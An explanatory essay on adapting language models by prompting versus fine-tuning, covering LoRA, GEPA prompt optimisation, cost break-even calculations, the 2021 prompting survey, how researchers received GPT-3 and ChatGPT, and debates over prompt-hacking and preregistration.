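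A fine-tuned model learns patterns specific to its dataset as well as the task. On a collection of fiction, the best small fine-tuned model scored 0.75 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32, but GPT-4o had written the labels, so much of that gap may come from the small model learning to imitate GPT-4o. On biographies labeled by humans, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.92 and 0.83.

Fine-tuned models can also come to depend on the form of the prompt. Christou and Tsoumakas trained some models on prompts that always contained two demonstrations. Those with half a billion parameters or fewer then averaged 0.778 with demonstrations and 0.373 without them. Models trained without demonstrations averaged 0.647.

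### LoRA: training a small addition to the weights

Christou and Tsoumakas could train 3-billion-parameter models on one consumer graphics card because they left the original weights unchanged. They used low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

A language model does most of its work by multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

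h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the vector that enters the layer and h is the one that leaves it. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so BA has the same shape as W₀. The rank r is small, and every row of BA is a combination of the r rows of A. Training can therefore change the matrix in only a few directions, which Hu and colleagues guessed would be enough to adapt a model that already has most of the ability it needs. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

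Changing W₀ directly means training d × k numbers, while LoRA trains r × (d + k). In GPT-3 a typical matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns:

- Full fine-tuning: 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 numbers.
- LoRA with r = 4: 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 numbers, or 1,536 times fewer.

Hu and colleagues adapted two such matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, which meant training about 19 million numbers, or 0.01% of the model. The file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred tasks would need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35,000 for a hundred full copies. Training also took less than a third of the memory that full fine-tuning needs. After training, BA can be added to W₀, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

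LoRA's smaller files didn't reduce accuracy. On MNLI, the large inference dataset, GPT-3 reached 89.5% with full fine-tuning and 91.7% with LoRA. On turning questions into database queries, it reached 73.8% and 74.0%. Hu and colleagues also found that GPT-3 performed significantly better with fine-tuning than with demonstrations, a comparison that was missing when the model came out. A LoRA rank of one worked nearly as well as 64 on their tasks, though they expected that a model learning a new language would need a much higher rank.

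Christou and Tsoumakas used QLoRA, a later variant that also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each. QLoRA also works for extracting names. *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, a review of medical text processing, describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that a team trained with QLoRA to find diseases, chemicals and genes. The model averaged an F1 of 0.897 and beat BioBERT, a BERT for biomedical text.

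LoRA removed much of the original objection to fine-tuning, which was that every task needs its own full copy of the model, but each task still needs labelled data and a training run.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

The studies above compare different models, but Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same information in two ways. They either fine-tuned it on a set of invented facts or put the facts in the prompt, then asked questions that required some inference.

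One test used the reversal curse, a known weakness of fine-tuned models. A model fine-tuned on sentences that give a fictional celebrity's name before a description, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", often can't supply the name when given the description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, Gemini almost always chose the right name from four options. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, worse than random guessing. Whatever the question was, the fine-tuned model chose the names of other celebrities, which did come after descriptions in the training data.

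The prompt's advantage was smaller on other tests, which used a made-up world of 110 categories with nonsense names. A model might read that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and then have to conclude that gruds are rony. On reversed statements and two-step inferences like this one, models answered better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Putting the facts in the prompt helped very little when the model had only one fact about a category and had to infer everything else from it. Fine-tuned models also did better than chance on reversals here, perhaps because they could infer the answer from related facts.

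Much of the gap closed when the researchers used prompting to prepare the training data. They had a language model read the facts and write rephrasings, reversals and consequences, then fine-tuned Gemini on the enlarged set. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the prompted one on the celebrities and often better on the nonsense categories. This method needs the extra computation only once, during training, whereas the model has to process a dataset in the prompt with every question.

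The experiment covers one older model, and Lampinen and colleagues note that nonsense words may have affected the results. It also concerns learning new facts, so the reversal curse is little evidence of how well a classifier can learn to sort reviews into categories from 25,000 labelled examples.

### Searching for better prompts in plain words

A user who can't change a model's weights can still use training data to improve the prompt. AutoPrompt did this in 2020 by swapping tokens, which required access to the weights and produced gibberish. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, had a language model rewrite the prompt in ordinary language instead. Their method works like this:

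1. Start a pool with one simple prompt.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, run the system on a few training tasks, and record its reasoning, its answers and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program.
3. Show these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it does better than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.
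5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA picks among the prompts that have the best score on at least one validation question, so a prompt that handles an unusual question well can be picked even if its average score is mediocre. Always rewriting the best prompt so far improved scores only about half as much.

One of the starting prompts told a model to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document it had found. GEPA's version tells it to search for the information that is still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

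Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B to compare GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model's weights, and with MIPROv2, an earlier method that searches for instructions and demonstrations together.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
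| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

GRPO got 24,000 attempts at each task, while GEPA got between about 1,800 and 7,100. GEPA still did better on every task except AIME, where a better task description presumably helps less than practice. The result shows how much a prompt can improve with few attempts, but not that prompts beat reinforcement learning in general. Other projects give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, and its one-point gain on HotpotQA suggests that it had barely started learning.

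Later tests have been less favourable. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer open models. On 250 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On HotpotQA neither model improved, and for Qwen, GEPA returned the prompt it had started with. However, Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the paragraphs they needed, whereas GEPA's gain on HotpotQA in the original study came from a system that had to search for documents.

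They also worked out how much apparent improvement a search produces by luck. If k prompts are all equally good and the program keeps whichever scores best on n validation questions, the winner's expected lead is roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, over questions, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the old one's. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, σ was 18.1 points, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 1.81 × 2.10 ≈ 3.8 points. The best prompt had led by only 1.3 points on the validation questions, and on new questions it did 0.8 points worse than the original. On mathematics, the lead was 6 points with a luck estimate of 3.4, and the improvement carried over.

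A prompt can also memorise its training tasks, as fine-tuned weights can. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a test on computer tasks, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, appeared to contain details copied from particular training tasks, and transferred badly to other tasks. Evidence conflicts on whether a prompt found with one model works on another. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues found with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores by 9 points on average, compared with 12 for prompts found with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which used algebra and science questions, prompts found with DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than handwritten ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

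### A break-even calculation

The choice often depends on whether a company would rather pay more per call or more up front. Suppose, using invented prices, that a company sorts 100-token messages with a 1,900-token prompt of instructions and demonstrations. At $1 per million input tokens, each message costs $0.002, ignoring the one-word answer. A small fine-tuned model would cost $0.00002 per message to run. Building it would cost $900 for 3,000 labels at $0.30 each, $80 for computing and $1,000 for an engineer's time, or $1,980 in all.

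break-even number of messages = one-off cost / (prompted cost per message − fine-tuned cost per message)

= 1,980 / (0.002 − 0.00002) = 1,000,000

At 50,000 messages a day, the fine-tuned model pays for itself in 20 days. At 1,000 a day, it takes almost three years, and by then the company will probably have changed its categories. The answer also depends heavily on the prompt:

| Prompted option | Cost per message | Break-even |
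|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, as above | $0.002 | 1 million messages |
| Provider charges a tenth of the price for the repeated 1,900 tokens | $0.00029 | 7.3 million |
| 100-token instruction, no demonstrations | $0.0002 | 11 million |
| Long prompt, model ten times as expensive | $0.02 | 99,000 |

Discounts for repeated text are now common, which weakens the old objection to paying for the demonstrations again with every input. Accuracy can matter more than these costs. If the fine-tuned model gets three more messages right in every hundred and each mistake costs five cents to fix, it saves another $0.0015 per message, and the first break-even point drops to about 570,000.

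### When to prompt and when to train

Labelled data is usually the first constraint. The number of examples fine-tuning needs to beat prompting varies. For the climate claims, 1,691 weren't enough, while a few dozen examples of some study types were enough for SciBERT. Some organisations already have labels from other work. A team at the University of Michigan, for example, had 149,702 clinical notes available to train a model that assigns billing codes for kidney disease (*Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*). A company with no labels can start with a prompt, but it will still need some labelled examples to test whether the prompt works.

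A prompt is easier to change than a fine-tuned classifier. Adding a category to a prompt means editing a line, while the classifier needs new examples and another training run. The fine-tuned model has the advantage when the task stays the same for years, because its owner keeps the model file. Valdes Gonzalez points out that the provider of a hosted model can update it, and the same prompt may then give different answers.

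Privacy is less of a reason to choose small models than it used to be. A hospital can run a fine-tuned BERT on its own computers, but the Michigan team sent patient notes to ChatGPT-4 through a privately hosted service that met US health-privacy rules. Giummarra and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a desktop-class Apple computer, using prompts alone.

LoRA requires access to the weights, or a provider that offers training as a service. GEPA needs only the model's outputs, so it works on models whose weights are not public. It also produces a prompt that people can read and correct, although 195 lines of instructions are harder to check than five.

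The two approaches also work together. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa sorts survey responses into topics and sends GPT-3.5 only those it classifies with confidence below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of sending every response to GPT-3.5.

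## The 2021 survey that named the paradigm, and how researchers received the change

Liu and colleagues put their survey of prompting online in July 2021, before FLAN or T0 came out and more than a year before ChatGPT. They defined the three steps of prompting and wrote that the field was in the middle of a "second sea change", in which prompting was replacing fine-tuning.

### Four paradigms

Liu and colleagues divided the history of statistical language processing into four paradigms, according to what people design by hand.

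| Paradigm | What people design | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning without neural networks | features | word identity, part of speech, sentence length |
| Supervised learning with neural networks | network architecture | convolutional, recurrent or attention-based networks |
| Pre-train, fine-tune | training objectives | predicting masked words, predicting the next sentence |
| Pre-train, prompt, predict | prompts | cloze, prefix |

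At first, labelled data was scarce, and experts made up for it by telling a program which properties of a text to use. Once neural networks could learn useful properties on their own, researchers turned to designing networks. The first major change came between 2017 and 2019, when pre-training followed by fine-tuning became standard. Pre-training takes so long that few researchers could try many network designs, so they worked on training objectives instead. For example, one team trained a model to predict which sentences in a document were important, and it became better at summarising.

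As the last row of the table shows, engineers who write prompts adapt the task to the model, instead of fine-tuning the model to suit the task.

The survey's common notation was probably as useful as its history. Schick and Schütze had written about patterns and verbalizers, and other groups had their own terms for much the same things. A single set of terms let Liu and colleagues compare dozens of methods with one another, and prompting with older fields. For instance, writing a prompt resembles rewording a search engine query, because in both the user looks for the right question to put to a system without seeing inside it.

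### 63 works in three years

The survey's timeline of prompting research dates each work by its first appearance online. It lists one work from 2018 (Trinh and Le's method for resolving pronouns), 11 from 2019, 15 from 2020 and 36 from 2021, up to 15 July. Eleven of the 2021 works appeared in April, as many as in all of 2019. Liu and colleagues thought GPT-3 might be the reason for the surge.

Most of these works dealt with text classification or with testing models for facts, as LAMA does. The survey explains that templates and answer words are fairly easy to write for those tasks and that the experiments take little compute. The evidence for a sea change therefore came largely from the tasks that were easiest to try. Researchers had done much less on extracting information from text, which is harder to express as a prompt.

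Liu and colleagues also noticed that researchers were shifting from searching for prompts made of words to training soft prompts. Training models to follow ordinary instructions has had more influence on how most people use prompts today, but the survey's timeline includes only a few works in that direction, such as Natural Instructions.

### What the label captured and what it blurred

The name "pre-train, prompt, and predict" described a change in how people set up a task. Nobody had to add an output layer, and one model could do many jobs. The name was less accurate about training, since almost half of the 63 works train the model's weights in at least some experiments. The timeline also includes T5, which its creators fine-tuned on each task. Liu and colleagues wrote that prompting "sometimes" needs no task-specific training, and that much of its success came from models built for fine-tuning,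 such as BERT.

The survey's claims are more cautious at the end than at the start. The introduction describes fine-tuning as a procedure that prompting "replaced", but the conclusion says that prompting "may represent another major change".

The cautious wording fits 2021 better. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) found that 46.7% of that year's papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main research archive, cited BERT. No other paper had reached 30% in a single year. A paper can cite BERT without using it, but the figure suggests that fine-tuning was near its peak when the survey announced its replacement. The survey was more accurate as a forecast. Most people now adapt their task to a model by writing text, though that model has usually had a lot of fine-tuning.

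### How fast the papers changed

Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) measured the change in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* by searching 7,650 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2023 for the term "language model" and the names of particular models. The share of papers that mention language models rose from 35% at the ACL conference in 2020 to 84% at the EMNLP conference in December 2023.

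The models that researchers mentioned also changed. At EMNLP 2020, BERT and its derivatives made up 55% of model mentions, and the GPT family made up 5%. Three years later, BERT's family made up 25% and GPT's made up 30%. Recurrent networks, the standard before BERT, fell from 20% to 2%.

The change was uneven across papers. Zhu and Rzeszotarski ranked the papers by how often they use the term "language model". In the top quarter, the BERT family's share of mentions fell from 56% to 19%. In the bottom quarter, where a language model is usually only a tool for some other purpose, the share rose by about three points and stayed above 40%. So researchers who studied language models moved to new ones quickly, while many who only used them kept BERT. This is consistent with the comparisons in the previous section, where small fine-tuned classifiers often still scored higher. However, mentions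 of a model are only a rough guide to method, since researchers can prompt BERT and fine-tune GPT-3.

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, counted papers about large language models at 77 leading conferences across computer science, not only in language processing. They classed BERT as a large language model.

| Year | Papers | Growth on the year before |
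|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | – |
| 2020 | 1,105 | 120% |
| 2021 | 1,595 | 44% |
| 2022 | 2,027 | 27% |
| 2023 | 3,854 | 90% |
| 2024 | 7,109 | 84% |

Growth was slowest in 2022, the year after the survey, and sped up again after ChatGPT. By 2024, more than 60% of papers at language processing conferences were about large language models, compared with about 20% at machine learning conferences and 10% at computer vision conferences. These counts don't separate prompting from fine-tuning, but they suggest that the change was fastest a year or two after Liu and colleagues described it.

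### GPT-3 and "API science"

Some researchers felt the shock well before the survey. In an oral history that Quanta Magazine published in 2025, 19 current and former researchers described the change. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and tried it on the topics of his PhD students' recent dissertations. It seemed to him that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. He said the field's classic tasks "just felt like they worked in one shot", apparently meaning on the first attempt rather than with one demonstration.

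Christopher Potts of Stanford expected GPT-3 to fail his logic questions and so show that it had only memorised impressive answers. After several attempts he had to admit to his research group that it was "much more than a party trick". Yejin Choi, now also at Stanford, remembered that GPT-3 was still often wrong. About two-thirds of the common-sense knowledge she got out of it was good, compared with close to none from GPT-2.

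These first impressions were recalled years later, and GPT-3's published scores were more mixed. It did no better than guessing on some tasks and far worse than fine-tuned systems on natural language inference. But much of what impressed people was how little work it took to get an answer, which benchmark scores don't measure. Nazneen Rajani, then a recent PhD, found it "mind-boggling" that she could teach the model a new task in three or four lines of ordinary language.

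Many researchers objected to studying GPT-3 at all. OpenAI kept the weights private and charged for access through an API. Some called research on the model "API science" and said that nobody could reproduce experiments on a product. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, recalled that people frowned on papers that were mainly about GPT-3. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen gave up on building another benchmark because testing GPT-3 seemed to her like doing free product testing for OpenAI. Others replied that researchers had to work on GPT-3 because it was at the frontier of the field.

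Most of the 26 researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed also doubted the scientific value of experiments on models they couldn't inspect. One, who worked on large models in industry, compared them to the Large Hadron Collider, a single expensive instrument that a whole science shares. Gururaja and colleagues noted that the comparison is weak in one respect, because the collider is a public project and most of these models belong to companies.

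### What researchers believed in mid-2022

Between the 2021 survey and the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) polled the field for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked people to agree or disagree with controversial statements and to guess how many others would agree. They reported on 327 people who had each published at least two papers in the field in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

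| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Most published research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

The first row has the poll's largest gap between what respondents believed and what they guessed the field believed. On average, they expected the field to be almost evenly split on scaling, but only about one in six agreed with the statement. The statement was strong, since it covers any important problem and excludes new techniques, so a person could reject it and still expect a great deal from larger models.

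Of those polled, 74% thought private firms had too much influence on the field, including 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry. Half expected that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar. Americans and academics were heavily represented, and more than a third of respondents had heard about the poll on Twitter, so these percentages may not hold for the whole field.

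A few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Liam Dugan, a new PhD student in Pennsylvania, read the questions at his first conference and thought the people who believed in scaling sounded "like nutcases".

### The projects that ended with ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a week before the EMNLP conference. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. At the conference he heard someone ask whether it would be the last one. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that researchers are used to losing a single project to a competitor, but that ChatGPT ended whole types of research, at least for academics.

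The change also affected jobs. At Hugging Face, where researchers had mostly chosen their own topics, Rajani's manager told her that the company had dismissed some of its research team, and that everyone else would now work either on pre-training models or on training them to follow instructions. At Pennsylvania, some PhD students formed support groups. Dugan didn't know anyone who quit, but he saw people lose interest in their work. At EMNLP in December 2023, the hallway posters he passed were all about prompting and evaluating language models.

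BERT had also ended projects in 2018. Julian Michael, then a PhD student, remembered many people dropping what they were doing. But BERT also created a great deal of work for people in universities, who could download it and fine-tune it for new tasks. After ChatGPT, there was less left to do, since with a strong prompted model, in Dugan's words, you "apply the language model and it's done".

That complaint has a precedent too. Researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described a cycle that follows each new method. First, a wave of easy papers applies the method to one task after another. When those run out, people start to examine its flaws and look for alternatives. One interviewee had become just as bored with fine-tuning BERT, which reliably gave a high score on a new task and left nothing more to say. Several interviewees considered prompting a paradigm shift or a promising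 direction, but most thought that current work on prompts, which one summed up as "ChatGPT for X", belonged to the easy first wave. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, a period of unusual excitement and worry.

The people in the oral history disagreed about whether language models were a paradigm shift. Tal Linzen of New York University said that ten years earlier he would never have expected typing an instruction to become the standard way to use a language model. Rogers thought the underlying principle had not changed since about 2013, when researchers began to use vectors learned from large amounts of text as a starting point for other tasks. Potts judged by whether people had stopped asking the old questions. He had worked for years on classifying the sentiment of sentences, which is now a side issue.

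Rogers, Linzen and Potts were answering different questions. Rogers is right that prompting continues an older idea of learning from raw text and using the result elsewhere. Linzen and Potts were talking about what users do and what researchers study, both of which have changed. Liu and colleagues define a paradigm by what people design, which is closest to Linzen's definition.

### An earlier upheaval

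Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, argued that the field had been through a similar change before. In 2005 Franz Och, who had recently joined Google, spoke at a machine translation workshop. His results slide showed translation quality rising steadily as the training text grew, up to a system Google had trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores. According to one of the paper's writers, who was in the room, academics feared for their grant applications and PhD students for their dissertations.

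For several years, university groups could not match Google's translations into English. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won the annual competition convincingly, using a program called KenLM that stored very large language models efficiently. Soon afterwards, neural networks replaced this approach. Saphra and colleagues concluded that gaps in scale tend to be temporary and that researchers can help close them. BERT, which many small laboratories couldn't afford to use when it came out, now runs on a laptop. They also noted that data can be as much of an obstacle as computing. Google's 2006 system translated only between Arabic and English, and machine translation is still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

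The history is only partly reassuring. Saphra and colleagues acknowledged that the computing needed for the largest models has been doubling in less than a year, much faster than hardware improves, and that the earlier gap closed because many people worked on it. Och's result also affected one task, while GPT-3 and ChatGPT affected most of the field at once. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees recalled that nobody used to expect a university system to match Google's accuracy, whereas reviewers now do.

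### Where the researchers went

Some of the field's work has since moved to other conferences. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 researchers who were established in language processing before 2021. Until 2020, 76% to 80% of their papers appeared at the field's own conferences and journals. By 2025 that share had fallen to 63%, while the share at general machine learning conferences had risen from about 4% in 2015 to 31%.

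Several of the works that changed how people use language models also appeared at machine learning conferences, including GPT-3, FLAN, InstructGPT, LoRA and the chain-of-thought paper. These conferences have grown faster than language processing ones, which could explain some of the shift toward them, but Jurgens found that individual researchers moved too. Those with the most citations were the least likely to leave language processing conferences. Of the people who began publishing in 2019, 5% published mostly at general machine learning conferences, compared with 21% of those who began in 2024.

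Researchers have moved to machine learning conferences less because their topics changed than because they chose to send the same kind of work there. One likely motive is attention. Jurgens matched similar papers and estimated that a paper at a machine learning conference gets 75% to 118% more citations than it would have at a language processing one.

Jurgens used an open model, Gemma 4, to decide which of 141,710 papers were about language processing, giving it a prompt of about 2,300 tokens with 16 examples. Xia and colleagues had also used a prompted model to pick out their papers. In 2019 this would have been a typical job for a fine-tuned BERT. Jurgens compared the model's answers with human labels on 402 papers and found an F1 of 0.94 overall, but 0.85 for machine learning conferences, where the model counted some general papers as language processing. The 31% may therefore be slightly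 too high.

### Is prompting a science?

One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed called prompt engineering "pseudoscience", and said the same of feature engineering, the main work in the survey's first paradigm. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, answered this kind of criticism by distinguishing prompt engineering from prompt science. Prompt engineering is the search for the best prompt for one model and one task, often without understanding why it works. Prompt science uses prompts as experiments to find regularities in how a model behaves, and its claims must be falsifiable, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves scores on mathematics tests.

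Under that definition, researchers were already doing prompt science when they gave models random labels or instructions about soup stock. Holtzman and Tan compare it to behavioural science, which studies people and animals by observing what they do rather than examining their nerve cells. One of their examples involves testing GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. After an exploratory study had reported many surprising abilities in GPT-4, a second group varied the prompts systematically. They found that the model could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding the same one, and that it did much better with shifts people commonly use online, such as 13. The pattern gives evidence about what the model learned from its training text, and the researchers found it without examining the weights.

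Holtzman and Tan also argue that prompting gets too little credit because its successes are given new names. Chain-of-thought prompting began as a way of writing demonstrations, became a five-word instruction, and was renamed "inference-time compute" when developers trained models to reason at length. They make the same point about the training behind ChatGPT, which they describe as essentially an automated form of effective prompting.

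The first example is convincing, but the second uses "prompting" too broadly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's weights on people's rankings, which improved its answers more than a carefully chosen prompt improved GPT-3's. Calling that prompting repeats the survey's problem of using one word for both writing an input and changing the weights. It is fairer to say that prompting often shows what a model can be made to do, and that developers then train models to do it reliably.

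Critics object that prompts are fragile. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) compare rewording a prompt until a language model produces the desired finding to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. They argue that even a slight change of wording can alter the results, which makes them nearly impossible to replicate, and that language models also carry biases that statistical tests don't have. Their advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it". They cite Meredith Ringel Morris, who wrote in 2024 that prompting is a poor interface that developers should phase out as soon as possible.

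Holtzman and Tan reply that a language model gives no answers until someone supplies a prompt, so researchers can sensibly test only the two together. If a better prompt gives a better result, the model was capable of that result. They add that a model's sensitivity to the prompt makes experiments more informative, because when a small change in the prompt alters the answer, researchers can see what the model is responding to.

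That reply works when the model itself is under study, but it doesn't answer Kosch and Feger's worry about using a model to measure something else. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a diet reduces calorie intake, and one prompt out of ten makes the model report that it does. This shows that the model can produce such a report, but it isn't evidence about the diet. Even when the model is under study, the reply is incomplete, because choosing the best of many prompts can exaggerate the model's abilities, as the calculation of lucky improvements in the previous section showed.

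The two sides can agree on one test. Holtzman and Tan propose checking whether a finding holds on other models, which separates general abilities from the quirks of one system. In-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting both hold across models, at least sufficiently large ones. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, used the same idea to guard against prompt-hacking. Researchers in other sciences often preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect data. That doesn't help much with an existing language model, because a researcher can quietly try many prompts first. They propose that researchers publish the prompt, settings and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards.

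Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they took to be none. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which was about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day as the lower-calorie one at least 53% of the time. When a combination gave a false finding on one model, it did not give one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets.

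They then followed their own procedure, publishing their plan on 25 March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven combinations that had produced false findings on the previous model, six no longer did.

The diet figure is the less reliable of the two. The test used 100 pairs of days, and a model guessing at random would choose the second day at least 53 times in about three runs out of ten. Some of those false findings were probably luck and wouldn't be expected to repeat. The reviews don't have this problem, because the true figure is zero, and the result was almost the same.

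The results support the critics' view that findings can depend on one prompt and one model. They also weaken the case for avoiding language models altogether, because the procedure detected real effects about as well as rerunning the analysis on the original model. However, about a quarter of the false findings survived the change of model, and a researcher who deliberately picked the combination most likely to carry over could get up to 40% of them to survive.
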